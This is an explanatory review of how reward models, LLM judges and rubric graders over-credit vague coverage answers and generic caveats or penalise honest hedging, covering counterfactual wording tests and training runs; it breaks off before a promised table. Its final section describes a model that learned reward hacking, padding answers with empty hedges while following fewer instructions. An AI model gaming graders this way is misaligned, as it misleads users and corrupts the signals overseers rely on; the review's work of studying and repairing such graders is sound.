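# Graders that over-credit hedging and generic caveats, and rewards that score stated confidence

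## What graders score, and what counts as hedging

A grader is anything that scores a large language model's answers during training or testing. Developers use graders to measure how good a model is and to train it to produce answers that score higher. Because this training reinforces whatever scores well, a quirk in the grader can become a habit of the model. Some graders give credit for qualifications, disclaimers, or touching on every possibility when a plain correct answer would serve the reader better. Others take marks off when an answer admits real uncertainty. Researchers have tried to fix these faults with rewards that score a model's stated confidence, which is the probability it gives that its own answer is correct.

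### One question, four answers

Take a medical question with a settled answer: which drug comes first when someone has anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can kill? *Evidence update for the treatment of anaphylaxis* recommends adrenaline, also called epinephrine. A model might reply in any of these ways:

- **Committed and right:** "Adrenaline. Inject it into the muscle of the outer thigh at once."
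- **Committed and wrong:** "An antihistamine. Give it at once."
- **Right, with a specific caveat:** "Adrenaline. Inject it into the muscle of the outer thigh at once. A patient who takes beta-blockers may not respond, and glucagon may then help."
- **Coverage answer:** "Several drugs may help, including adrenaline, antihistamines and corticosteroids, depending on the patient. Seek medical advice."

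The antihistamine answer is dangerous because it delays epinephrine; *Epinephrine nasal spray for the treatment of anaphylaxis* lists antihistamines as a third-line treatment. The glucagon caveat is sound, matches the advice in *Epidemiology, Mechanisms, and Diagnosis of Drug-Induced Anaphylaxis*, and changes what a particular reader should do. The individual lines of the coverage answer are harder to fault because every drug it lists has some place in treatment, but it omits the one thing the question asked for.

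### How a score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train on graded answers. The model answers each question several times, a grader scores every attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used sixteen answers to each medical or scientific question. Its training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer only with the others in its group, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Because of that division, a small quirk in the grader can have a large effect. If all sixteen answers are right and eight of them carry a stock disclaimer that earns 0.02 extra, training reinforces the disclaimer about as strongly as it would reinforce correctness if eight answers were right and eight wrong.

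Three sorts of grader supply most of these scores. The oldest of them in chatbot training is the reward model, a neural network that outputs one number for a question and an answer. As Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, describe, people or other language models compare pairs of answers, and the network learns from their choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, write as

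$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(W(Q,R_1) - W(Q,R_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $W$ is the network's score for an answer to question $Q$, and the left side is the probability that answer $R_1$ beats answer $R_2$. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $R_1$ leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. The formula has no term for correctness. The coverage answer's score rises if annotators without medical training tended to pick the answer that looked thorough. If they tended to pick the one that sounded sure, the antihistamine answer's score rises instead, and the glucagon caveat may lower the best answer's score.

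A judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that asks it to choose between two answers or to rate one. Left to itself it can have the same leanings as a reward model. A rubric narrows its task to a list of criteria for the question at hand, each with a weight. The judge marks criterion $j$ as met ($c_j = 1$) or not met ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

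Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, call adding up the points of satisfied criteria a common approach. Its weakness is that meeting one criterion can make up for missing another. For example, a rubric from Gunjal and colleagues concerns the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Two of its seven criteria are essential, applying the dosing formula and stating the safe dose for the first four hours. In training, Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With these weights, an answer that met every criterion except stating the dose would still get 81% of the reward.

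Rubrics can list faults as well as merits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which an answer earns a negative criterion's weight by avoiding the fault listed. A rubric could therefore withhold credit from answers with empty caveats, if its writer listed such caveats as a fault.

The remaining grader is the right-or-wrong checker, which compares an answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is a rubric with a single criterion. A caveat does not change the score. The score for a coverage answer depends on how the checker finds the answer to compare. In their multiple-choice tests, whenever a program failed to extract a final choice, a language model checked whether the response contained the correct option. A response that listed every option could in principle pass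 that check.

For example, an invented rubric for the anaphylaxis question gives 5 points for naming adrenaline as the first drug, 3 for saying where to inject it, 2 for mentioning other drugs and 2 for advising medical help.

| Answer | Rubric, strict judge | Rubric, lenient judge | Checker that needs one final answer | Checker that looks for "adrenaline" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed and right | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
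| Committed and wrong | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, specific caveat | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage answer | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

The lenient judge accepts a mention of adrenaline as if the answer had put it first, and that alone makes the coverage answer score higher than the committed, correct one. Such leniency is plausible. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a training judge had credited a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In about a fifth of them, the training judge had checked only that the answer was on the right topic.

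### Four kinds of caution

"Hedging" is a loose word in this literature, and it covers at least four things that a grader may treat in opposite ways.

Hedging words soften a claim without replacing it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) gives "somewhat" and "possibly" as examples. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) calls such phrases weakeners, and its test of judges relies on the fact that they don't change whether an answer is correct. If someone is asked for the first prime above 50 and says "I'm not sure, but 53", the answer is still right.

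A generic caveat would fit almost any answer, doubtful or not. Such caveats are common in medicine. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patient questions to four chatbots and found that 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional. A patient learns almost nothing from the presence of that advice, but its strength was informative, because all four systems gave firmer and more urgent referrals for the more urgent cases. So a phrase that looks like boilerplate may still vary with something the reader needs to know, and a grader that strips out every referral would lose that information.

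Disclaimers about the model's own limits seem less informative. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek put a health disclaimer in every text-only answer. When the questions involved images, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell to 28% across all the systems in the study. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, used ten invented eye complaints to test whether disclaimers marked the riskier answers, and found that they did not. All five of ChatGPT-4o's answers about a scratched cornea were potentially harmful, and none carried a disclaimer. None of its answers about a stye was harmful, but most carried one. Ten cases are too few to settle much, but the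 result doesn't support the idea that a disclaimer signals a riskier answer.

A coverage answer gives many possibilities without choosing among them. Bharadwaj and colleagues study a similar problem they call vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. Knebel and colleagues offer a scale for telling coverage from commitment: a single diagnosis, a list with a favourite, a list without one, or no diagnosis. The median answer from both ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 was a list without a favourite. When either chatbot gave a single diagnosis, it was always correct, but ChatGPT-4o did so in only 16% of its answers and DeepSeek R1 in 20%. Some of the lists were surely proper, since not every complaint pointed to one disease, and a list is evasive only when the facts in the question would have supported a choice.

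Abstention is declining to answer, as in "I don't know". Unlike a hedged answer, it gives the grader nothing to check. A right-or-wrong checker gives it zero, the same as a mistake. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) repeats a point from earlier work by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks score this way, so a blind guess always has a higher expected score than an honest refusal.

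A finding about one kind of caution does not carry over to the others. A grader may well penalise "I'm not sure, but adrenaline" and reward "several drugs may help". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* notes that evaluations have mostly examined hedging, stated confidence and abstention separately, which makes such mixed behaviour easy to miss.

### Telling useful doubt from empty doubt

Two measures help to say when an expression of doubt is worth anything. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct: of all the answers to which a model attaches 70%, seven in ten should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the shortfall. It sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

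$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures separation, or how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

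Suppose three models each answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right. They differ only in the confidence they state.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100% on five, 40% on five | 5 of 5, then 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 100% on five, 80% on five | 5 of 5, then 2 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.86 |

There are 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. In the last two rows, the right answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in 6. Counting each tie as half gives 18/21, or 0.86. All the calibration error in the last row comes from the five harder questions, where the model's stated confidence is 80% but its accuracy is 40%. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use the case in the first row to show that a constant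 confidence equal to overall accuracy brings ECE to zero while giving right and wrong answers identical scores. A reader can learn the model's average accuracy from that confidence, but not which answers to check. ECE also changes with the choice of groups, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn. Proper scoring rules, whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one, avoid the constant-confidence loophole.

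The same test applies to caveats if we treat them as a crude confidence score with two values, present or absent. A caveat is useful if it appears mostly on wrong answers. If it appears on every answer, its AUROC is 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly count a model that hedges on every response as a calibration failure.

Most graders score one answer at a time, but calibration and separation can only be measured across many answers. A single "I'm not entirely sure" doesn't show whether the model writes it everywhere or only in hard cases.

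### Two complaints

Critics make two seemingly contradictory complaints about current graders, the first being that they reward empty caution. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models and judges favour vague answers more than people do. They suggest that the training data may penalise broad statements less because they are harder to prove false. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same effect in a training run that wasn't designed to produce it. After LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, was trained on pairs rated by a judge, it used "seems to" about four times as often across three benchmarks and "suggests" about three times as often, while "possibly" rose by only a fifth. Hedging therefore increased, but nobody compared the new hedges with the accuracy of the claims they softened, so it is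 unclear whether they were empty.

The second complaint is that graders punish honest doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out the order that an unbiased reward model should follow when it is competent at the task:

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, unsure}) \ge r(\text{wrong, unsure}) \ge r(\text{wrong}).$$

Their ranking allows a hedged right answer to score slightly lower than an unhedged one. A grader is biased if it scores a hedged right answer below a wrong one, or a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. All five reward models they tested showed a significant preference for the confident wrong answer over the hedged one. The ranking leaves out coverage answers, abstentions, and caveats like the glucagon one, which adds information instead of doubt, so a grader could follow it fully and still give too much credit for breadth.

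Studies disagree about how far the second fault comes from people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises research that traces it to the human raters behind preference data, who tend to prefer answers without expressions of uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* found instead that human judges went by correctness and ignored the hedges, while hedges did affect the language models' judgments. The most likely explanation is that the raters had different tasks. The human judges in the second paper had to say whether an answer was correct, whereas raters of preference data say which answer they like better, and reward models learn from those preferences.

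## Tests that change only the wording of an answer

An answer full of caveats usually differs from a blunt one in other ways too. It tends to be longer, and the model may have hedged because the question was hard. If a grader scores the two differently, the caveats may not be the reason. A fairer test is to change one feature of an answer's wording, keep the facts the same, and check whether the score changes. Researchers call the two versions a counterfactual pair.

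### Rewriting an answer twice

The editor is usually a language model, and language models seldom make only the requested change. A model told to make an answer vaguer may also tidy a clumsy sentence or drop an aside. A grader that favours tidy prose would then score the vague version higher for a reason unrelated to vagueness.

*RATE* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing two rewrites with each other instead of comparing a rewrite with the original answer. The model rewrites the original to add the feature, then rewrites that version to remove it. The grader scores both rewrites.

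Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model gives the original answer 5.0 and adds 0.4 for tidier prose and 0.3 for vagueness. The vague rewrite is also tidier, so it scores 5.7, and vagueness seems to be worth 0.7. The second rewrite stays tidy but removes the vagueness, so it scores 5.4, and the gap between the two rewrites is the true 0.3. This works only if both rewrites are equally tidy. If the second rewrite adds another 0.1 of polish, the measured effect shrinks to 0.2. The method also fails when another feature changes along with the one being tested, for example when an answer becomes broader and turns into a list at the same time.

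### Vague answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the double rewrite to vagueness. They used 100 questions, 78 that people had written about language technology research and 22 similar ones that the team generated. GPT-4o wrote the answers and both rewrites. The team told it to make the vague version an overview that touched on many related topics without much detail on any of them, and to make the other version go deeper into the most relevant aspect at about the same length. Each pair therefore contains something close to a coverage answer and a specific one. Neither prompt mentions hedging words.

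Four reward models scored the pairs, and three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the two versions. Three people also voted on each pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how often a grader favoured the vague version, and how often its choice differed from the human majority. They call the second figure "miscalibration", but "disagreement" is clearer because the figure has nothing to do with stated confidence. The first figure doesn't determine the second, since a grader and the human majority could each favour the vague version in half the pairs and still disagree on every pair.

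The reward models favoured the vague version about 61% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs, whereas random choice would have disagreed on about half. The judges also disagreed with the human votes, most of all on vagueness and length.

These numbers should be treated with some care. The questions needed expert knowledge, so the three people who voted on vagueness had co-written the paper, whereas paid outsiders voted on the other features. The three agreed well with each other, but they knew the purpose of the study and could probably spot the vague version. All four reward models were also trained on the same collection of human preferences, Skywork, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

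Formatting may matter as well. In the paper's example, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one is organised under labelled topics such as data, approaches and applications. Reward models in the same study chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, so some of the apparent preference for vague answers could come from their formatting. The example's question, about how researchers have studied clarification questions, also lends itself to an overview, though the human majority still preferred the specific answer.

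Averaged over the five features in the study (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the presence of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices, so the reward models favoured features that people mildly disliked. The training data could explain this for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 Skywork pairs and found that when only one answer was structured, human raters had picked it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

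Vagueness is harder to explain this way. Its correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as on the edited pairs, where reward models scored the vague version higher much more often than people chose it. The paper suggests that vague claims are harder to prove false. That could explain why reward models don't penalize vagueness, but it doesn't obviously explain why they reward it. They may do so as a side effect, if they learned to reward lists and broad overviews tend to look like lists. Nobody has tested either explanation directly.

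### Training the lean out of a reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer into a vague one. They added the new pairs to the training data with the original winner still marked as better. With a thousand such pairs, the share of contests that the vague version won fell by 29.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.5 to 43.2), and disagreement with people fell by 22.7 points (9.4 to 36.0). Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

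The other features had mixed results. Disagreement fell by 17.0 points for jargon but only 3.4 for length, and it rose by 4.7 for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy. The intervals for length, structure and sycophancy all include zero. Averaged over the five features, disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. A joint repair for length, jargon and vagueness also cut the vague version's share of wins from about 61% to 38.5%.

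The vagueness result is the most encouraging of these, but the repair and the test both used GPT-4o to rewrite answers, with the same kind of instructions. The reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of writing an overview, in which case they could still over-credit vague answers from other models. The new training pairs also always mark the vague answer as worse, and none shows a broad answer as the better one. When a symptom has several plausible causes, a doctor should list them, but a reward model repaired this way might score that list too low. RewardBench is too coarse to show whether it does.

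### Hedging words added to right and wrong answers

EMBER, the benchmark in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, instead adds a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" and leaves the claim alone. The phrases come from the twenty expressions of uncertainty that language models use most, in proportion to how often the models use each one. GPT-4o inserted the phrases, and people checked that the results read naturally.

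EMBER has two parts. In the first, a judge gets a factual question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and marks the model's answer correct or incorrect. This part has 2,000 items, half with answers from GPT-4 and half with answers from Bing's chatbot. In the second part, which has 823 items, the judge gets an instruction with one right and one wrong response, but no reference answer, and must pick the right response. The table gives results for both parts, and its first four columns cover only GPT-4's answers.

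| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers rejected, plain | Wrong answers rejected, hedged | Right response picked, both plain | Right response picked, only it hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
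| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Llama-3-8B rejected more wrong answers when they were hedged, but only because it rejected more hedged answers in general. Since 844 of the answers were right and only 156 were wrong, its overall accuracy dropped from 87% to 54%. Larger judges were mostly less affected, though GPT-4o lost 19 points of accuracy on right answers, compared with 3 for Llama-3-70B. GPT-4-turbo was slightly more likely to accept an answer when it was hedged, whether the answer was right or wrong.

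EMBER also has versions with phrases of certainty, such as "very confidently". Most judges scored these a little below plain statements, so they were not simply rewarding confident wording. When GPT-4o compared a plain right response with an emphatic wrong one, it picked the right one 95.1% of the time, up from 93.3% when both were plain. So plain statements did best, emphatic ones came next, and hedged ones did worst.

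People showed no comparable penalty. Nine annotators, three for each version, graded the same 100 answers against references. They were 87.3% accurate on the plain and emphatic versions and 87.0% on the hedged one. The test covered only grading against a reference, not choosing between two answers as preference raters do.

Hedges had a larger effect when the judge compared whole models. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time, and adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers cut that to 22.8%. This drop of almost 36 points is about twice the same judge's 16.5-point drop when one response was right and the other wrong. The comparison between models included many pairs in which both answers were right or both wrong, where wording could more easily decide the outcome.

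One weakness of EMBER is that its hedges vary a lot in strength. "I'm not sure, but" is mild, while another item begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives an answer. A judge could reasonably treat that as a partial abstention, even when it has the reference. Some of the lost accuracy may come from phrases like that.

### Newer tests of judges

EMBER used judges from 2023 and 2024, so its exact numbers are outdated. Later studies find a smaller penalty and help show when it appears.

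Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, built 5,120 short answers from 320 factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer has an assertive and a hedged form. They always gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, a reference answer. Their five-question pilot seemed to confirm EMBER, because the judge accepted 95% of right answers in assertive form and only 60% in hedged form. When they checked the errors, they found that some of the Hindi templates were so awkward that the judge could plausibly have misread them. With better templates and more questions, the judge accepted 99.8% of right assertive answers and 99.9% of right hedged ones.

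The preference came back when the judge compared two answers. When both were right, it picked the assertive one over the hedged one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and called the other four ties. Its instructions allowed ties, and when both answers were wrong, it called one in 1,134 of 1,280 pairs. Correctness still outweighed wording almost every time, with the judge picking a hedged right answer over an assertive wrong one in 1,277 of 1,280 pairs.

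This result comes from one small judge on easy questions, with the answer supplied and only gentle hedges like "I think" and "probably". It doesn't overturn the EMBER result for GPT-4o, where the larger penalty may come from stronger hedges or from reference answers that were harder to match. It does show that a clumsy edit can easily make a judge look biased when it isn't. A preference that only breaks ties can still matter a great deal in training, because GRPO can turn a small difference between equally correct answers into a strong training signal.

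In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave newer judges a harder test, using 500 items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. They rewrote the wrong answers with phrases like "It is definitively established that" and the right ones with phrases like "It is possible that". Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8%, and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The judges did much worse when the wrong answer cited fake authorities, choosing the right answer 78.8%, 51.0% and 71.2% of the time, respectively.

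These judges clearly coped with the contrast in tone, but the study has no version in which both answers are plain, so some of the two weaker judges' errors (about 7%) may be ordinary factual mistakes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates such mistakes from bias by counting an error as bias only if the judge chose correctly before the edit. Without that step, a judge that was already wrong would look the same as one swayed by the edit.

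Yin and colleagues also tried warning the judge about confident phrasing before it chose. Accuracy rose to 96.4% for Gemma and 96.0% for gpt-oss, and stayed at 99.0% for Claude. However, the hedged answer is correct in every item of this test, so a judge that always picked it would score 100%. The warning may have made the judges more careful or just made them favour hedges. Testing the same warning on pairs where the wrong answer is hedged would show which.

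### A confidence score after the answer

Adding a confidence score after an answer, and leaving the answer itself untouched, avoids the rewriting problem. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* with RewardBench, whose items each contain a preferred and a rejected answer. They added a prompt asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They made two copies of an answer and gave one a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a random score from 0 to 3.

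The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the preferred or the rejected one. This is arguably fine for good answers, where high confidence is justified, but for bad answers the low-confidence copy should score higher. When the researchers gave the rejected answer a high confidence number and the preferred answer a low one, the reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than before.

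This is probably the clearest evidence that reward models give higher scores for confidence itself, because the two copies differ only in stated confidence. But that confidence is given as a number, and chatbots seldom end an answer with "Confidence: 8". Fein and colleagues found that five reward models preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, which suggests that ordinary phrases have a similar effect.

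Leng and colleagues repaired a reward model by training it on four versions of each pair. Write $y_c$ for the preferred answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one, and $h$ and $l$ for high and low stated confidence. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big) + \log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The first term falls when high confidence raises the score of a good answer, and the second falls when low confidence raises the score of a bad one. A flat bonus for confidence gains nothing overall, because it helps one term and hurts the other. After this training, the reward model favoured low confidence on rejected answers, and its choices between answers without a confidence score hardly changed.

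The repair for vagueness lacks this balance because it trained reward models to penalize vagueness wherever it occurs. Leng and colleagues instead trained theirs to score doubt according to the quality of the answer. A grader needs something like this second kind of training to stop rewarding empty caveats without punishing honest doubt. But the grader must then distinguish good answers from bad ones, and when it mistakes a bad answer for a good one, it will reward the model for being sure of it. The "good" answers here are the ones marked as preferred in the RewardBench-style pairs, which are not always correct.

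### Padding under a rubric

Rubric scores ought to be harder to sway with wording, because the judge checks specific criteria. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu tested this in *RubricRobustness*, using HealthBench, a benchmark for medical answers, and WildBench, a benchmark for general questions. They damaged answers by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences, or adding irrelevant ones, and they increased the amount of damage in steps. According to *RubricRobustness*, a trustworthy grader should lower its score for every kind of damage.

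Changing sentences to their opposites lowered scores quickly. Irrelevant additions lowered them much less, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter. This is unsurprising with an additive rubric, because adding a useless sentence doesn't undo a criterion the answer has already met. The score falls only if a criterion penalises filler or the judge loses track of the good parts.

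Judges without a rubric vary more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other. Three favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. When one answer was cut short instead, all five identified the complete version with 88% to 100% accuracy, so the preference for padding doesn't come from an inability to tell whether an answer is complete.

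### Do the results conflict?

Bharadwaj and colleagues found graders that favour vague answers, while EMBER found graders that mark down hedged ones. The type of test may explain the difference. Graders might reward breadth in open comparisons but penalise hedging words when they have a reference answer. The table shows what the studies found in each setting.

| Edit | One answer, with a reference | Two answers, with a reference | Two answers, no reference |
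|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words added | Most judges accept fewer right answers (EMBER); no change (Datta and Baitalik) | Hedged answer loses nearly every tie between right answers (Datta and Baitalik) | Hedged right answer loses more often to a wrong one (EMBER) |
| Breadth added, detail removed | No result | No result | Broad answer wins more often than people think it should (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |

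The top row contradicts that reading. Hedging words also lost in open comparisons, and the judge had a reference in the one test where they weren't penalized. The type of edit explains the results better than the setting does. A hedge makes an answer less committed without adding anything, while a broad overview adds what looks like content and can sound confident. For example, "supports health, and enhances well-being" contains no hedge. Training a model on a grader that penalizes hedges and rewards broad overviews would encourage it to make many shallow points confidently.

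The bottom row has empty cells because none of these studies gave a broad answer to a judge that had a reference answer. The studies therefore don't show how often a real judge would accept an answer that merely lists the correct one among others.

There is also a question of whether marking down hedges is always a mistake. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and hedges on 20% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A judge who has no idea of the correct answer should then put the chance that a hedged answer is right at 54%, because

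$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54.$$

A judge without a reference answer has good reason to trust hedged answers less. EMBER adds hedges regardless of whether an answer is right, so in its tests they carry no information, and a judge that treats them as a warning sign loses accuracy. A judge with a reference can check the answer, so the penalty for hedging in EMBER's question-answering part is stronger evidence of a fault. The distinction matters less for training, because a grader that sensibly distrusts hedges will still reward the model more for leaving them out, even when the doubt is real.

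### Edits that nobody has isolated

None of these studies tests the effect of adding only a generic disclaimer, which is surprising because "consult a professional" is among the most familiar chatbot caveats. The nearest evidence is the irrelevant padding in RubricRobustness. A disclaimer is at least on topic, so a grader that doesn't penalize off-topic filler probably wouldn't penalize a disclaimer either. Some rubrics may even reward one, if they include a criterion for advising the user to seek help. But a reward model could just as well treat a disclaimer as a sign of a weak answer, and the tests with hedging words give some reason to expect that.

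A simple experiment would add a stock disclaimer to right and wrong answers, then compare each with a copy that has a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. The neutral sentence controls for length, which some graders reward by itself. Human votes on the same pairs would show whether a change in score was a mistake. Separate results for medical, legal and everyday questions would show whether the grader distinguishes questions where the disclaimer is useful from those where it isn't.

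Specific caveats need a separate test, because a grader that gives no credit for "seek medical advice" might also give none for the note that a patient on beta-blockers may need glucagon. The test would replace a useful caveat with an empty one of equal length and check whether the score falls.

The largest gap in these tests is that the hedges may not reflect the model's own doubt. In EMBER and its successors, the researchers decide where the hedges go, and the model that wrote the answer may have been quite certain. A better test would use the model's own uncertainty by putting hedges on the answers it gets wrong when asked repeatedly, then putting the same number of hedges on randomly chosen answers and comparing the total scores. A grader that rewards calibration should give the first arrangement a higher total score. A grader that looks at each answer alone and can't check the facts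 would probably score both the same.

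## Training runs against graders that pay for hedging or coverage

Scoring tests can show that a grader has a preference, but not how much that preference will affect a model's answers over hundreds of training steps. When a model raises its reward without improving its answers, researchers call this reward hacking. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a reward that deliberately favours hedging words. This is the only experiment below about hedging itself. The rubric experiments are about coverage, although one also tracks safety disclaimers, the closest thing in these studies to a generic caveat.

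### A planted liking for hedging words

The experiment used prompts with instructions that a program can check. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote the answers, and the researchers sorted them by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Most of the preference pairs they built from these answers contrasted a correct answer with an incorrect one in the same tone, and marked the correct answer as better. The rest contrasted a hedged answer with a confident one, where both were correct or both were incorrect, and marked the hedged answer as better. These hedging pairs made up 10% of one dataset and 20% of another. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on each dataset, then trained Llama against its scores.

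No pair required a choice between hedging and correctness, so the data don't determine how much hedging should make up for a missed instruction. A reward model that outputs a single number still has to weigh one against the other.

Accuracy rose early in training and then fell. With 20% hedging pairs, the model used far more hedging words and followed fewer instructions. With 10%, accuracy still declined, but the model did not obviously use many more hedges. One test prompt was a riddle about something that is easy to get into and hard to get out of. At step 32, the model answered "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino". By step 112, it attached "possibly" to three statements, including "you can guess possibly due to".

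The reward credited those hedges whether or not the answer was right, so they were unrelated to doubt. GRPO probably made the hedging worse, because it amplifies small differences in reward once every answer in a group follows the instructions.

The planted bias favors hedging, while tests of real graders usually find a bias against it. Most judges in EMBER penalized hedging words, as did the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. So the experiment shows what a reward that favors hedging would do to a model, but not that such rewards are common.

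### Merging scores that are nearly equal

Viswanathan and colleagues blame oversensitivity, their term for reward models giving different scores to equally good answers. A model asked to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner could correctly say Novak Djokovic or Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, at −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

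Their repair, reward clustering, needs no retraining of the reward model. It works on the group of answers to one prompt:

1. The reward model scores each answer four times, each time with a random 2% of its units switched off. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout, and the spread of the four scores gives a rough idea of how uncertain the score is.
2. For each pair of answers, a formula gives the probability that their scores differ by less than a tolerance $\Delta$.
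3. Answers go into the same cluster only if every pair in it has a high enough probability of being that close.
4. Each answer's reward becomes the rank of its cluster, a whole number.

If answers $i$ and $j$ have estimated scores $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ with standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, the probability in the second step is

$$P(|r_i-r_j|<\Delta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

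where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

In this invented example, a correct answer scores 4.2 points more than a wrong one, and hedging adds 0.8 points. Every standard deviation is 0.5, the tolerance is 2, and two answers need a probability of at least 80% to share a cluster. In the second half of the table, the hedging bonus is 3 points.

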